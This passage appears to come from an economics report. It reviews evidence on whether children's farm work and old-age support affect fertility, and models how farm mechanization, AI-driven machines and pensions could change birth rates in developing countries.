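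Later fieldwork also found that food flows mainly from parents to children. In *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015) tracked food production and sharing among 1,254 Tsimane' people in Bolivia for an average of 14 months, asking families about twice a week who had produced what and who had eaten it. Fathers in their thirties gave their children a net 1,737 calories a day, and mothers gave about 1,042. Men in their early twenties gave their parents about 280 calories a day. Mothers did not clearly receive more than they gave until their seventies, and fathers did not at any age.

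Evidence from Côte d'Ivoire is a better guide than evidence from foragers to Niger or Nigeria, where most families farm or trade. In *Evaluating the Economic Returns to Childbearing in Côte d'Ivoire*, Stecklov (1999) treated a child as an investment, with parents providing money and goods in the early years and receiving them later. The average child returned roughly −8 per cent a year over the parents' lives. At that rate, $100 spent on a child is worth about $19 after 20 years. The return varied with the parents' age at the birth, which Stecklov offers as a reason why older couples are often the first to use modern contraception.

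The Bangladeshi evidence is more favourable to Caldwell. Mead Cain, who recorded how children in one village spent their time in the 1970s, estimated that boys produced more than they consumed from about the age of 12. By 15 they had made up for everything they had consumed since birth, and by 22 they had made up for a sister's consumption as well. A couple with one son and one daughter would therefore break even only when the son was 22. Whether they came out ahead depended on how long he kept working for them after that.

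Lee and Kramer (2002), in *Children's Economic Roles in the Maya Family Life Cycle*, did similar accounting for subsistence farmers in Yucatán, Mexico, and got a less favourable result. By the time they left home, boys at 22 and girls at 19, they had produced 82 and 76 per cent of what they had consumed, respectively. Parents aged 50 to 65 still produced more than they consumed.

These results count heavily against Caldwell's original claim, since they come from different continents and ways of living and most of them agree. They count much less against the idea that children's work affects the number of births. If a Maya boy's work covers 82 per cent of his consumption, his parents provide the other 18 per cent. If he stopped working and consumed as much as before, they would have to provide between five and six times as much. Similarly, the woman in the Becker model whose children each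 bring in $8 and cost $40 loses money on every child, but she still has more children than she would without their help. Caldwell's theory depends on whether children give their parents more than they receive, but a change in the net cost of a child can affect births whether or not they do.

By the thirteenth year of a Maya marriage, the children together produced more than half of what they consumed, and after the twentieth year more than 80 per cent. Without the children's work, the parents would have had to work two or three times as much in some years to raise the same number of children. Kramer (2004) concludes in *Reconsidering the Cost of Childbearing* that older children's work allows parents to keep having more, even though each child consumes more than it produces overall. Machines that replaced teenagers' work could therefore make a fifth or sixth child harder to support while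 hardly affecting the first.

Caldwell accepted part of the criticism in *On net intergenerational wealth flows* (2005). He wrote that children's farm work may not quite have covered their consumption just before fertility began to fall, though much depended on how long they kept working for their parents as adults. He now put more weight on the insurance children provided, whose value to parents he called "almost unlimited".

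Lee's figures for the United States in the 1980s support the other half of the original theory, that fertility is low where children are a net expense. American parents spent about $81,000 on raising each child, without counting their time, and old people went on giving to their grown children. Wealth flowed to the old only through the government, mainly as pensions and medical care. Lee points out that these public transfers don't reward people for having children, because everyone pays the taxes and receives the pension regardless of family size. But family transfers also run downwards in rural Côte d'Ivoire, where fertility is high, so the difference in fertility can be explained by the size of these transfers but not by their direction.

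### Why parents might want a child who costs more than it returns

Lee suggests that children may work like fire insurance, which people buy even though the average customer pays in more than they get back. Few people in a poor country may live long enough to become helpless, so the average support children give is small, but being helpless and alone is bad enough that parents would give up a lot to avoid it.

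For example, a mother who lives on $500 a year might spend $20 a year on a child for 20 years, or $400 in all. If one mother in four is later too frail to work for ten years, with only $50 a year of her own, and her child gives her $100 a year during that time, she receives $1,000. That averages $250 across all mothers, which is $150 less than each spent on her child.

Becker's model measures well-being by the logarithm of consumption, so a dollar matters more to someone who has few. Going from $500 to $480 lowers the mother's well-being by 0.04 a year, or 0.8 over the 20 years. Going from $50 to $150 when she is frail raises it by 1.1 a year, or 2.7 after allowing for the ten years and the one-in-four odds. The child is a poor investment, but it makes her much better off. If she had saved the $400 instead, she would have had $40 a year from it when she was frail, even if none of it had been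 stolen or lost its value.

Children also provide benefits that Lee's accounts of food and goods leave out. A household with several grown sons is harder to rob and has more influence in village disputes, and children can nurse a parent through malaria. This help may require little of the child and be worth a great deal to the parent. Old people contribute in ways that are just as hard to count. Lee describes research on Indian farms which found that bad weather cut profits only about half as much where the oldest family member was over 60, perhaps because that person remembered earlier droughts. He adds that the cause could run the other way, because grandparents may choose to live with their more prosperous children.

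The insurance argument is weak because it fits almost any measurement. Children count as profitable if wealth flows up from children to parents, and as insurance if it flows down. Lee himself says that these possibilities make it very hard to test Caldwell's theory definitively. The old-age security motive, the wish to have children partly for support in old age, needs a different kind of test, in which parents' need for support changes while the rest of their lives stays much the same. The introduction of a pension comes close to this.

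### Other explanations of falling fertility

Falling births have several possible explanations besides the economic value of children, and the oldest is better child survival. Parents who want four children to grow up need five births if one child in five dies, but only 4.2 if one in twenty does. Hannusch and Yum point out that better survival reduces births without reducing the number of surviving children, yet both have fallen during the long decline of fertility. They conclude that something else must have contributed, such as schooling, child labour or the old-age security motive.

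Parents may also have extra children as a precaution against losing some, which would make the effect of child survival on births larger. But the measured effect is small. Gobbi and colleagues cite a study of many countries over the twentieth century in which a 1 per cent fall in child mortality went with a 0.14 per cent fall in fertility. At that rate, halving child mortality would take a country from 5 births per woman to about 4.5. *Relationships between infant mortality, birth spacing and fertility in Matlab, Bangladesh* notes that closely spaced births raise child mortality, so part of this link may reflect the effect of fertility on mortality.

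Contraception, by contrast, brings the number of births closer to the number that parents want. Hannusch and Yum express the number of births as the number wanted plus the unwanted births that contraception fails to prevent. In their example, women want 3 children and would have 1.75 unwanted births without contraception. Fully effective contraception would reduce the total from 4.75 to 3, and births would fall further only if people wanted fewer children. Hannusch and Yum cite an estimate that about 39 per cent of pregnancies in developing countries are unplanned.

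Supplying contraception has had widely varying effects on fertility. Gobbi and colleagues report that family planning programmes have cut fertility by 5 to 35 per cent, and that the most effective ones also improved child health and campaigned hard for small families. But in trials in three sub-Saharan African countries, free access to contraception had a negligible effect on births. The most likely reason is that most couples who wanted to avoid a birth could already do so, or that couples in the trials still wanted large families.

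These explanations compete most directly over Bangladesh. Its fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1975 to 2.3 in 2011, when the country was still poor. *Geographic disparities and determinants of fertility outcomes in Bangladesh* credits this largely to a family planning programme, with contraceptive use rising from 5 per cent of couples in 1975 to 52 per cent in 2017–18. *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline* (2013) compares explanations based on mortality, economics and the spread of norms, using detailed data from rural Bangladesh. The economic ones fitted best, though the explanations overlapped. The researchers interviewed 799 women, and those who moved to cities and earned more had fewer children, according to *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013).

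The two findings are compatible. Comparing women within one area can show why some had fewer children than others, but it will miss much of the effect of a programme that reached nearly all of them. That study also uses "economic" broadly, to include what parents invest in themselves as well as in their children. It is good evidence that costs and opportunities affect how many children people have, but it doesn't separate out the effects of children's work or the support they give their parents in old age.

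Norms about family size are the remaining alternative explanation. People may have five children because their sisters and neighbours do, and feel out of place with two. Gobbi and colleagues cite research on American women with immigrant parents, who had about 0.4 more children if their families came from high-fertility countries. These women all faced American wages, schools and pensions, so the difference probably came from inherited views about the right number of children. Hannusch and Yum describe de Silva and Tenreyro's model of developing countries since 1960, in which rising education alone lowers fertility only modestly, and campaigns for smaller families make it fall much faster.

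### How much is left for economic value

In the best overall check, Gobbi and colleagues found that differences in income per head accounted for about 60 per cent of the differences in fertility across countries in 2010. Differences in education accounted for about the same share, and child mortality for more than three-quarters. But changes in income, education and child mortality between 1960 and 2010 each accounted for no more than 7 per cent of the differences in how far fertility fell. Fertility has fallen more slowly in Nigeria than in Ethiopia, for instance, although Nigeria is richer.

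This is a strong reason to be wary of predicting births from growth forecasts, with or without automation. It is a weaker test of whether the economic value of children affects how many parents have, because none of those measures records the work children do on the farm or the support they later give their parents. A country can grow richer from oil, for example, while its farmers still depend on their sons. A better test would use evidence from places where children's work or their support for their parents changed.

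Gobbi and colleagues also suggest why economic changes often fail to affect birth rates. In their model, customs, norms and health set a floor and a ceiling on family size, and parents respond to costs and benefits only between those limits. Their example for sub-Saharan Africa today uses a floor of five children per woman and a ceiling of seven. If costs alone would lead a couple to have four children, the floor keeps them at five, and a further rise in costs has no effect. Automation could then reduce the value of children's work without changing the number of births.

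The floor of 5 is only an illustration, and it is too high for the whole region, since Nigeria is already below it. Floors can also change, because the customs behind them, such as marrying early or leaving the land to one heir, can weaken as people leave farming. The model still complicates forecasts, because two countries could lose the same amount of children's work to the same machines, and births might fall immediately in one and not at all in the other.

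## Farm machines and the demand for children's work

A farm machine makes children less useful to their parents only if it reduces the work that children do. Tractors are used mostly for ploughing, while most of children's work is in other jobs that take many hours but little strength. *Child labour on farms in Africa* (Sumberg and Sabates-Wheeler, 2023) lists hoeing, planting, carrying, minding animals and looking after younger siblings as work that children do, mostly on farms that belong to parents or relatives. In a teaching case from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, a 12-year-old weeds and drives birds off the crop.

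Vos and Takeshima (2021), in *Agricultural Mechanisation and Child Labour in Developing Countries*, used household surveys from seven countries to measure how common children's work is. In Ethiopia, about a third of children aged 5 to 14 were working in 2015–16, nearly all of them in farming. In Nigeria, 28 per cent worked in the weeks after planting in 2018, but only 10.5 per cent in the weeks after the harvest. Nigerian and Tanzanian children mainly prepared land, planted and weeded, while Ethiopian children spent more of their time harvesting and threshing. In Tanzania, more than one child in ten was mainly responsible for some part of livestock care.

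### How a machine changes the remaining work

Farmers usually mechanize the heaviest job first, which is breaking up the soil. Machines for planting, weeding and harvesting often come much later. A tractor can still reduce children's work, because thorough ploughing kills weeds at the root and leaves fewer to pull up. The tractor also frees adults to do jobs they had left to children, and a family that gives up its oxen no longer needs a child to herd them.

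But a tractor also lets a family plant more land. Suppose a family prepares two hectares by hand and each hectare needs 40 days of weeding, for a total of 80 days. If the family hires a tractor and plants three hectares, the weeding rises to 120 days. The children have less weeding to do only if better ploughing cuts the weeding on each hectare by more than a third. Vos and Takeshima add that some machines, such as threshers, can bring children into a job by removing the need for strength.

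Weedkiller saves far more of this work. Bhandari and Ghimire's *Rural Agricultural Change and Fertility Transition in Nepal* cites research that found weeding an acre took 12.4 days by hand and 0.4 days with weedkiller.

### The plough and family size today

The oldest evidence concerns the animal-drawn plough. The economist Ester Boserup argued that women and children did much of the work where people farmed with hoes, but that ploughing requires strength, so men took over the fields and women worked at home. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2011), in *Fertility and the Plough*, examined whether this history still affects births. They used records on 1,267 ethnic groups to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs, and compared these shares with total fertility rates in 2007 across 160 countries.

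Women had 1.1 fewer children in countries where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than in countries where nobody's had, after allowing for income and several historical conditions. Comparing only countries on the same continent reduced the difference to 0.8. This is surprising because women who work at home give up fewer earnings when they have a child, which should lead to larger families. Alesina and colleagues suggest that the plough also made children less useful, mainly by reducing the need for weeding, and that this had a larger effect on family size.

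The difference persists among people who no longer farm in the old way. In the 1970 United States census, immigrant women from countries with a stronger plough tradition had fewer children, and so did the daughters of immigrants from those countries. These effects were about half as large as the differences between countries. Inherited views about family size probably explain much of the gap, as with the immigrants' daughters in the research on norms.

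To test whether the plough was the cause, the economists compared places suited to wheat and rye, which benefit greatly from ploughing, with places suited to sorghum and millet, which benefit less. The estimated effect was larger, at 1.5 to 1.7 children, but much less precise. It is causal only if the choice between these crops affected family size solely through the plough. Wheat and millet regions differ in many other ways, so the finding is better treated as a strong correlation. The weeding explanation is also an interpretation, since the data do not cover children's work. But if it is right, family size could take generations to adjust fully to a weeding machine.

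### Farm tools and births in Nepal

A study in Nepal's Chitwan Valley comes closer to the decisions of individual families. Bhandari and Ghimire followed 970 farm households, each with at least one married woman aged 15 to 45. Interviewers recorded each household's tools and chemicals in 1996. The researchers then counted births for 115 months, or about nine and a half years, starting in 1997. The average household had 1.49 births in that time.

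Households that ploughed with a tractor had 0.24 fewer births than otherwise similar households that did not. Those that owned another modern implement, such as a thresher, sprayer or corn sheller, had 0.35 fewer. Households with more land to work or more animals to look after had more births. Each additional cow or buffalo was associated with 0.12 more births.

These are correlations. The births came after the survey of tools, so they cannot have caused families to use tractors, but couples who wanted few children may have been quicker to modernize. Bhandari and Ghimire controlled for schooling, contraceptive use, ethnicity, distance from town and other factors. Their results for chemicals are a partial check on whether modern-minded families had fewer children regardless of machinery. If so, households that used fertilizer should also have had fewer, but they had about as many births as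 other households. Pesticide use had no clear link to births either, perhaps because few farmers used pesticides on staple crops and most still weeded by hand.

The method could make the effect look too small or too large. It compares households with equal numbers of animals, so it misses any births that parents avoid because a tractor lets them keep fewer oxen. But many of the women could still have children after the study ended, so some births may only have been postponed.

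### Tractors and children's work in seven countries

Vos and Takeshima studied children's work rather than births. In most countries they had data on the same child in several years, so they could compare years when the family used a tractor with years when it did not. The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of each outcome with tractor use. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

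| Country | Farm households using tractors, latest survey | Child does any work | Child works and misses some school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 3% | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Ghana | 15% | −8.5 | −32.0* |
| Nigeria, after planting | 4% | −15.2* | −7.5* |
| Tanzania | 17% | +6.0* | +1.6 |
| Nepal | 25% | −17.7* | −3.9 |
| Vietnam | 52% | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| India, semi-arid areas | 65% | −2.5* | 0.0 |

Tanzania is the main exception. In families there that used tractors, more children looked after livestock or worked outside farming. Vos and Takeshima suggest that where schools are hard to reach, machines may only move children from one job to another.

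Some of the largest estimates are hard to believe. Tractors could not have reduced the share of children in Ghana who both worked and missed school by 32 percentage points, because that share was only about 8 per cent in 2013. Ghana was also the only country without repeated data on the same children, and the researchers had to rely on whether anyone nearby owned a tractor. In the six countries other than India, simple comparisons between households with and without tractors show differences of only about 2 to 5 points. Vos and Takeshima call the effects "only modest at best" and think the effects depend largely on whether mechanization raises the family's income.

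Comparing the same child at different times removes the influence of anything about the family that stays the same, but not of a good year, when a family can afford both a tractor and school fees. The results are therefore stronger evidence than ordinary correlations, but they do not firmly establish cause. Even if the Nigerian estimate is right, tractors have hardly changed children's work nationally, because only 4 per cent of farm households use them. A fall of 15 percentage points in the share of children who work in those households lowers the share among all farm children by about 0.6 points.

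### A randomized test in India

For *Mechanizing Agriculture* (2021), Caunedo and Kala held a lottery among about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Because the winners were chosen at random, the results are causal. Winners received vouchers for renting tractors and other equipment, with a driver, during the 2019 season. The vouchers were worth 2,100 rupees for farmers with less than four acres and 3,500 rupees for those with more land. Some winners received half the value in cash.

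Winners became 30 percentage points more likely to rent from the participating company. They used the extra machines only to prepare land, yet they needed less labour at every stage of farming, with the largest reductions at the stages they had not mechanized. Caunedo and Kala think machines made the work more uniform, so that relatives spent less time supervising hired workers. Income from outside the farm rose by 3.6 per cent, though this estimate is imprecise, and output per acre did not clearly change.

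The experiment recorded labour by sex and by whether workers were relatives or hired, but it did not measure births. It supports the idea that a machine can reduce work at tasks it does not perform, which may include tasks children do on other farms. Farmers saved mainly on hired labour, so some of the effect falls on families that work for their neighbours.

### A pest that cut farm earnings

The boll weevil, a beetle that feeds on cotton plants, entered Texas from Mexico in 1892 and had spread through almost all of the cotton-growing US South by 1922. It typically halved a county's cotton production within five years. Wind and weather largely determined when it reached each county, so the timing of its arrival is useful for separating cause from coincidence.

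Ager and Herz (2019), in *Structural Change and the Fertility Transition*, compared counties that grew a lot of cotton with counties that grew little, before and after the boll weevil arrived. They used census records from 1880 to 1930 covering millions of married women. In a county with a typical amount of cotton, farm household income fell by about 8 per cent, and the number of children under five per married woman aged 20 to 39 fell by 0.017.

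This is good causal evidence. Births had followed similar trends in both groups of counties before the weevil came, and women over 40, who were mostly past childbearing, showed no change. In Louisiana, births also fell in cotton-growing areas relative to areas that grew sugar, which the weevil does not eat. But the effect was small. The number of young children per woman fell by 0.45 over the whole period, and Ager and Herz estimate that the weevil accounted for about 2 per cent of that decline.

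Children's work changed more. Across the region, an average of 23 per cent of 10- to 15-year-olds had a job. In counties with a lot of cotton, that share fell by more than 4 percentage points, and regular school attendance rose by 2.5 points. The share who neither worked nor regularly attended school rose by almost 2 points, so some of those who lost work did not go to school instead.

Ager and Herz explain that births fell among families that stayed in farming and among those that left. The families that stayed were poorer and could afford fewer children. Those that moved into manufacturing found it harder to combine work with childcare, and their children had less paid or useful work to do. Families that left farming had about 0.25 fewer children under five than those that stayed.

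To measure the two effects separately, Ager and Herz also used the First World War, when the United States government raised demand for tobacco by buying huge amounts for its soldiers. They attribute 29 per cent of the decline in births within marriage between 1880 and 1930 to all the growth in manufacturing, most of which the weevil did not cause. A 10 per cent fall in farm income would explain about 3.5 per cent of the decline. These shares are less certain than the finding that births fell, because they depend on the assumption that cotton and tobacco affected births only through farm income and manufacturing jobs.

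### Crops that raised farm earnings

From the mid-1960s, international research centres released new varieties of wheat, rice, maize and, later, other crops that produced far more food per hectare. Their spread became known as the Green Revolution. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimate that these varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. This is the increase in output per hectare with the use of land and labour held fixed, not the increase in total farm output.

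To estimate the wider effects, the economists used existing differences in the crops that countries grew. Rice and wheat growers benefited early, while countries that relied on cassava, sorghum or millet, many of them in Africa, had to wait until the 1980s. In a country with half its workers in farming, 10 per cent higher yields lowered the total fertility rate by about 10 per cent, for example from 6.0 to 5.4. Infant mortality fell by a similar proportion. Schooling rose, though this estimate is imprecise.

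Fertility fell enough to outweigh the fall in deaths, so population growth slowed. Gollin and colleagues calculate that a ten-year delay to the new crops would have left developing countries with 223 million (about 4 per cent) more people in 2010. They also found that higher yields reduced the share of people working in farming and limited the growth of cropland. In this case, better technology did not create more work by enlarging farms.

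Gollin and colleagues intend these estimates to be causal, and the crop releases do not seem to have depended on countries' own prospects. But the case is weaker for births than for yields. Before 1965, population was already growing at different rates in countries that later gained more from the new crops and those that gained less, although adjusting for this made the effect on population slightly larger. The effect was also clearest among rice growers, several of which, including Indonesia, Thailand and Bangladesh, ran strong family planning programmes in the same decades. Those programmes may explain some of the decline attributed to the crops.

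### How opposite changes in income can both lower births

The two events moved farm earnings in opposite directions but had several other effects in common.

| | Boll weevil | High-yielding crops |
|---|---|---|
| Farm earnings | Fell | Rose |
| Share of people in farming | Fell | Fell |
| Schooling | Rose | Rose |
| Infant or child mortality | No clear rise | Fell |
| Children's work | Fell | Not measured |
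| Births | Fell | Fell |

The income effect alone would have reduced births in the first case and raised them in the second. The hypothetical poor household from the simple model of family size illustrates how births could fall in both. The mother could earn $400 a year, has other resources worth $600, and gets help worth $8 a year from each child. She has 6.25 children on average.

If a pest reduces her earnings and other resources by 10 per cent and leaves the children with nothing useful to do, the number of children falls to 5. If the value of the children's help had also fallen by only 10 per cent, the number would have stayed at 6.25, so in this example the whole decline comes from the lost help. The real families that stayed in cotton may also have had fewer children because they were poorer. The weevil reduced both their income and the value of their children's work, so the two effects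 cannot be fully separated in the data.

Now suppose better crops make food cheaper, businesses grow, and the mother takes a job in town that pays $800. Her children can no longer help, and each one costs her twice as much in lost earnings. She can afford more but has only 3.5 children. Better infant survival would reduce births further.

### From tractors to weeding robots

AI-driven farm machines could affect children's work more directly than tractors have. Robots that weed, drones that scare birds and collars that keep cattle within a boundary would do jobs that children do now. Vos and Takeshima expect robots and other digital tools to reduce child labour by at least as much as tractors, but they did not test this. If they are right, the estimates for tractors may understate the effect of these newer machines. The Nepalese results would then suggest fewer births too, though none of these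 studies measures births after machines arrive on African farms.

The effect on births would depend on whose farms used the machines. Automated farms abroad could push down the price of maize or cotton, which would lower both a family's earnings and the value of its children's work. In the simple model, births would then hardly change. A weeding robot on the family's own land would replace the children's work but leave most of the family's other income in place, so births would fall.

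AI advice that raises yields is more like the new crop varieties. The family would still do the work, so at first its income could rise and births could increase slightly. In the Green Revolution, births fell over decades while people left farming and more infants survived. AI advice might also lower births over decades if it raised yields by a comparable amount and people could find other work.

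That last condition may not hold under broad automation. Cotton farmers in the American South could go to work in mills and factories, and the growth of manufacturing explains far more of the fall in births there than lower farm income does. If machines took over farm work while AI and robots took over the jobs people might move to, many families would stay on the land with less work for their children. Needing less help from children would still tend to lower births, but the larger historical effect, from parents taking jobs outside farming, would be much weaker.

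## Children as old-age insurance

Parents who no longer need their children's help on the farm may still need money from them in old age, and automation could leave grown children with less to give. Parents might then have fewer children because each child would provide less support, or they might have more because it would take more children to support a parent. The two main models of the old-age security motive predict different responses.

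Poor people look to their children for support in old age because they have few other ways to provide for it. Ray (1998), in *Population Growth and Economic Development*, points out that an insurer cannot easily check whether a street hawker's income has dropped. Poor people can save only a little, so they often keep inherited land or jewellery and sell it only in an emergency. Le, Kudrna and Piggott (2025), in *Fertility and Education Decisions in Developing Countries*, found that fewer than one in twenty Indonesians aged 60 and over had any income from assets in 2014. Old people's own work and money from their children each provided more than 40 per cent of their income.

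### Support that grows with every child

Hannusch and Yum add old age to the simple model in which children cost only the parent's time. The parent reaches old age with probability π and then lives on an amount v from each child. She chooses this number of children:

n* = φ(1 − θ + θπ)/(1 + θπ)

As before, φ is the number of children she could raise if she did nothing else, and θ is the weight she puts on her own consumption rather than on children. With the invented values θ = 0.5, π = 0.8 and φ = 10, she has 10 × 0.9/1.4, or about 6.4 children. She would have five if she had no chance of reaching old age, so the old-age motive accounts for the other 1.4.

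The support from each child, v, does not appear in the formula. Suppose a mother has six children who each give her $50 a year, so she lives on $300. If automation halves what they can give, another child would give her $25 instead of $50. But she would be living on $150, and in this model an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The two changes cancel exactly, so she has as many children as before and is poorer in old age.

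They no longer cancel if she has other income in old age. Hannusch and Yum add a pension, ψ, and show that a larger one lowers births. The number of children then satisfies

θ/(φ − n) = (1 − θ)/n + θπ/(n + ψ/v)

The left side is the consumption she gives up to have another child. The right side is the enjoyment the child brings plus the value of its support. With the same numbers as before, a pension worth the support of five children lowers births from 6.4 to 5.9, and one worth the support of ten lowers them to 5.6. If the pension is $250 a year, each child gives $50 in the first case and $25 in the second. So where parents have a pension, halving the children's support reduces births by about 0.3. Rent from land would have the same effect as a pension.

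Parents who can save reliably would have far fewer children. In Hannusch and Yum's version with savings and no support from children, the same numbers give 3.6 births. This is below five because the parent has to spend more time earning money for her old age. Longer lives have opposite effects in the two versions. If the chance of reaching old age rises from 0.5 to 0.8, births rise from 6.0 to 6.4 where children support their parents, but fall from 4.0 to 3.6 where parents save.

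Le and colleagues fitted a more realistic model to Indonesian data. In the model, parents earn uncertain incomes, save, and decide whether to pay for high school, and each grown child gives them 4 per cent of its income. When the economists removed this support, births fell from 2.8 to 2.5 and the share of children finishing high school fell from 73 to 48 per cent. Among parents who had not finished high school, the share of children finishing fell from 53 to 15 per cent, while births fell only from 2.9 to 2.7. When the economists instead raised support to 12 per cent of income, births rose to 3.4.

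These results depend partly on the model's assumption that halving a person's income makes an extra dollar only about 1.4 times as valuable to them, instead of twice as valuable. This assumption alone makes births fall when support weakens, even for parents with no other income. The simulation also removes a custom while leaving children's earnings unchanged, whereas automation could reduce those earnings.

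### Support from at least one child

Mead Cain, the demographer who recorded children's work in Bangladesh, proposed a different model. In his "safety-first" model, parents first make sure that they will not be destitute in old age, and only then weigh other costs and benefits. Rossi and Godard (2019), in *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility*, use a version that Ray put into mathematical form. A child provides for its parents with probability s. It may fail to do so because it dies, moves away, earns too little or neglects them. One child who provides is enough. If q is the highest risk of destitution that parents will accept, their target is the smallest number of children, n, for which

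(1 − s)^n ≤ q

If each child has an even chance of providing support, parents who accept a 10 per cent risk of having none in old age need four children, because three leave a risk of 12.5 per cent and four reduce it to about 6 per cent. If each child's chance falls to 0.3, they need seven. A pension large enough to live on, which parents receive with probability p, multiplies the risk by 1 − p. The last column of this table uses a p of 0.5.

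| Chance that a child provides (s) | Target without a pension | Target with an even chance of a pension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 16 |

In this model, parents therefore have more children when support from children is weaker, and fewer when a pension is available. Once the chance of a pension reaches 90 per cent, parents don't need children for security in old age.

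The model stops being useful in the bottom rows, since nobody can plan for 22 children. Ray notes that such calculations may play no part in decisions about family size where the custom of supporting parents has almost vanished. He cites economic historians who attribute falling births in nineteenth-century Britain to the emigration of grown children, which made children worth less to their parents. Births could thus rise as children's support starts to weaken, then fall as parents stop counting on it.

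The model also assumes that one child can support both parents, which may not hold if automation lowers wages without removing jobs. If parents need help from at least two children, and each child still has an even chance of providing it, the risk of too little support is 11 per cent with six children and 6 per cent with seven. The target therefore rises from four children to seven.

In the second step of Cain's model, parents decide how many children they want given children's work, schooling costs and the mother's lost earnings. They then have that number or the number they need for safety, whichever is larger. If they need seven for safety but would otherwise want five, a weeding robot that lowers the number they want to three has no effect on births. Even a fully reliable pension would reduce births no further than five if the family still needed the children's work.

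Two details in Ray's chapter raise the targets. If parents expect support only from sons, a target of four means four sons, and therefore about eight children. Parents can also have another baby if one dies, but they are usually too old to replace a grown son who cannot find work. Suppose half of all children fail to provide. If those children all die in infancy, a couple who want one survivor need two births on average, because they can stop when a child survives. If the failures come in adulthood, the couple need four births in advance to keep the risk that no child provides below 10 per cent. Losing work to automation is a failure in adulthood.

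### Which model is more plausible

Rossi and Godard note that the safety-first model can be a special case of an ordinary economic model in which extra consumption loses value very quickly as people get richer, so the disagreement is mainly about how bad it is to have almost nothing. In Hannusch and Yum's model, halving an old person's income doubles the value of an extra dollar. If it quadrupled that value, a child who gave half as much would be worth twice as much to a parent with no other income, and parents would have more children. Quadrupling seems more realistic for people close to hunger, but Hannusch and Yum's assumption is probably better for a trader with a house to rent out.

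In *Children as insurance*, Pörtner (2001) treats children as imperfect insurance. In his model, births may rise with income among the poor and fall with income among the better-off.

There is little direct evidence for the safety-first model. Cain compared villages in Bangladesh with three villages in India that also faced severe risks. The Indian villagers could borrow money and get public relief work, which helped them avoid selling land in bad times and reduced their need for children as insurance. The Bangladeshis had nothing comparable, and their children remained valuable to them. The comparison is suggestive, but so few villages could differ in many other ways. *Insecure old-age security* (Jellal and Wolff, 2002) cites a study by Jensen that supports Cain's model. It also cites research in Malaysia which found that couples with enough wealth to support themselves in old age waited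 longer between births. Wealthier couples may also want smaller families for other reasons.

*High fertility as risk-insurance* (1986) rejects Cain's argument on logical and empirical grounds. It concludes that risk adds nothing to the theory of fertility, and that nobody has shown that births can fall only after comprehensive social security is in place. Births in Bangladesh later fell steeply without such a system, which supports the second conclusion. Pensions could still lower births, even if births can fall without them.

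### Parents who give and children who give

Economists also disagree about which generation supports the other. In a model by Boldrin and Jones, children care about their parents' well-being and so support them in old age, which is partly why parents have children. In a model by Barro and Becker, parents care about their children's well-being and give to them. According to Rossi and Godard, the first model predicts that pensions strongly affect births, while the second predicts that pensions explain very little of the variation in births.

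Suppose the government taxes four grown children $50 each and pays their mother a $200 pension. If she had children partly for their support, she now has less reason to want a fourth. If she had instead been giving them money, she can hand the $200 back. Everyone then has as much as before, and she has no reason to want a different number of children.

The models also suggest different effects of automation. In Boldrin and Jones's model, children who earn less can give their parents less, so the effect on births depends on how badly the parents need the money. In Barro and Becker's model, parents worry about their children rather than their own old age. If they expect their children to earn little, they may have fewer so that they can help each one more.

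Parents can care about their children and also want them as support in old age. *The old age security hypothesis reconsidered* (1985) shows that better provision for old age is certain to lower births only if parents care about neither the number nor the welfare of their children. Parents who do care may spend some of what they gain from the new provision on having more children. Rossi and Godard found that births fell after Namibia extended its pensions, and they regard this as support for Boldrin and Jones. Evidence that parents give their children more than they receive from them over a lifetime does not rule out the old-age motive, since children can still serve as insurance.

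### When all the children fail together

Ray and Rossi and Godard treat each child's failure as separate from the others'. This is reasonable for an accident or a family quarrel. It is not reasonable for a common shock, an event that hits all of a family's children at once. Their formula is easy to extend. Let c be the chance of an event that leaves every child unable to provide, and let s be the chance that a child provides if the event does not happen. The risk of destitution is then

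c + (1 − c)(1 − s)^n

Having more children reduces only the second part. The table shows the target for parents who accept a 10 per cent risk and have no pension.

| Chance that a child provides (s) | No common shock | c = 0.05 | c = 0.09 | c = 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | No number is enough |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | No number is enough |
| 0.3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | No number is enough |

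A small common risk raises the target, because parents must reduce the other risks to compensate. Once c reaches 0.1, it equals all the risk they accept, so no family is large enough. Cain's model does not specify what parents do then. They might have only the children they want for other reasons, or they might keep having children to reduce the risk a little. With c at 0.2 and s at 0.5, going from four children to six reduces the risk only from 25 to 21 per cent, a small benefit for raising two more children.

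A pension can help where more children cannot, as long as the same shock does not also stop the pension. If c is 0.15 and s is 0.5, no number of children is enough without a pension, but five are enough with a 50% chance of receiving one. In this unusual case, an unreliable pension could raise births by making safety possible for parents who had given up on it. A nearly certain pension would still remove the need for children.

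Some shocks that affect the whole family work differently. Jellal and Wolff show that "prudent" parents have more children in response to a shock that adds or removes an amount unrelated to the number of children. Prudent here means preparing for a risk one cannot avoid, for example by saving more.

The two kinds of shock have different effects on how much a fifth child adds to the well-being of a mother of four. Suppose she has $100 a year of her own in old age and each child gives her $50, so she lives on $300. If her well-being is measured by the logarithm of her consumption, a fifth child who also gives $50 adds 0.15. Suppose instead that harvests are equally likely to be very good or very bad, raising or lowering her income by $150. A fifth child still gives $50 in the bad case, when she needs it most, and adds 0.20 on average. But if the risk is to the children's own earnings, and it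 is equally likely that all of them can give $100 or that none can give anything, a fifth child gives nothing in the bad case and adds only 0.09 on average. Her average income with four children is $300 in all three cases.

Automation could give parents more or less reason to rely on children for support in old age. If automated farms abroad push down the price of maize, a mother earns less from her own plot, but a son who drives a taxi can still help her, so she has more reason to want children. If automation takes away the work her children do, they are less able to help her, so she has less reason to want them.

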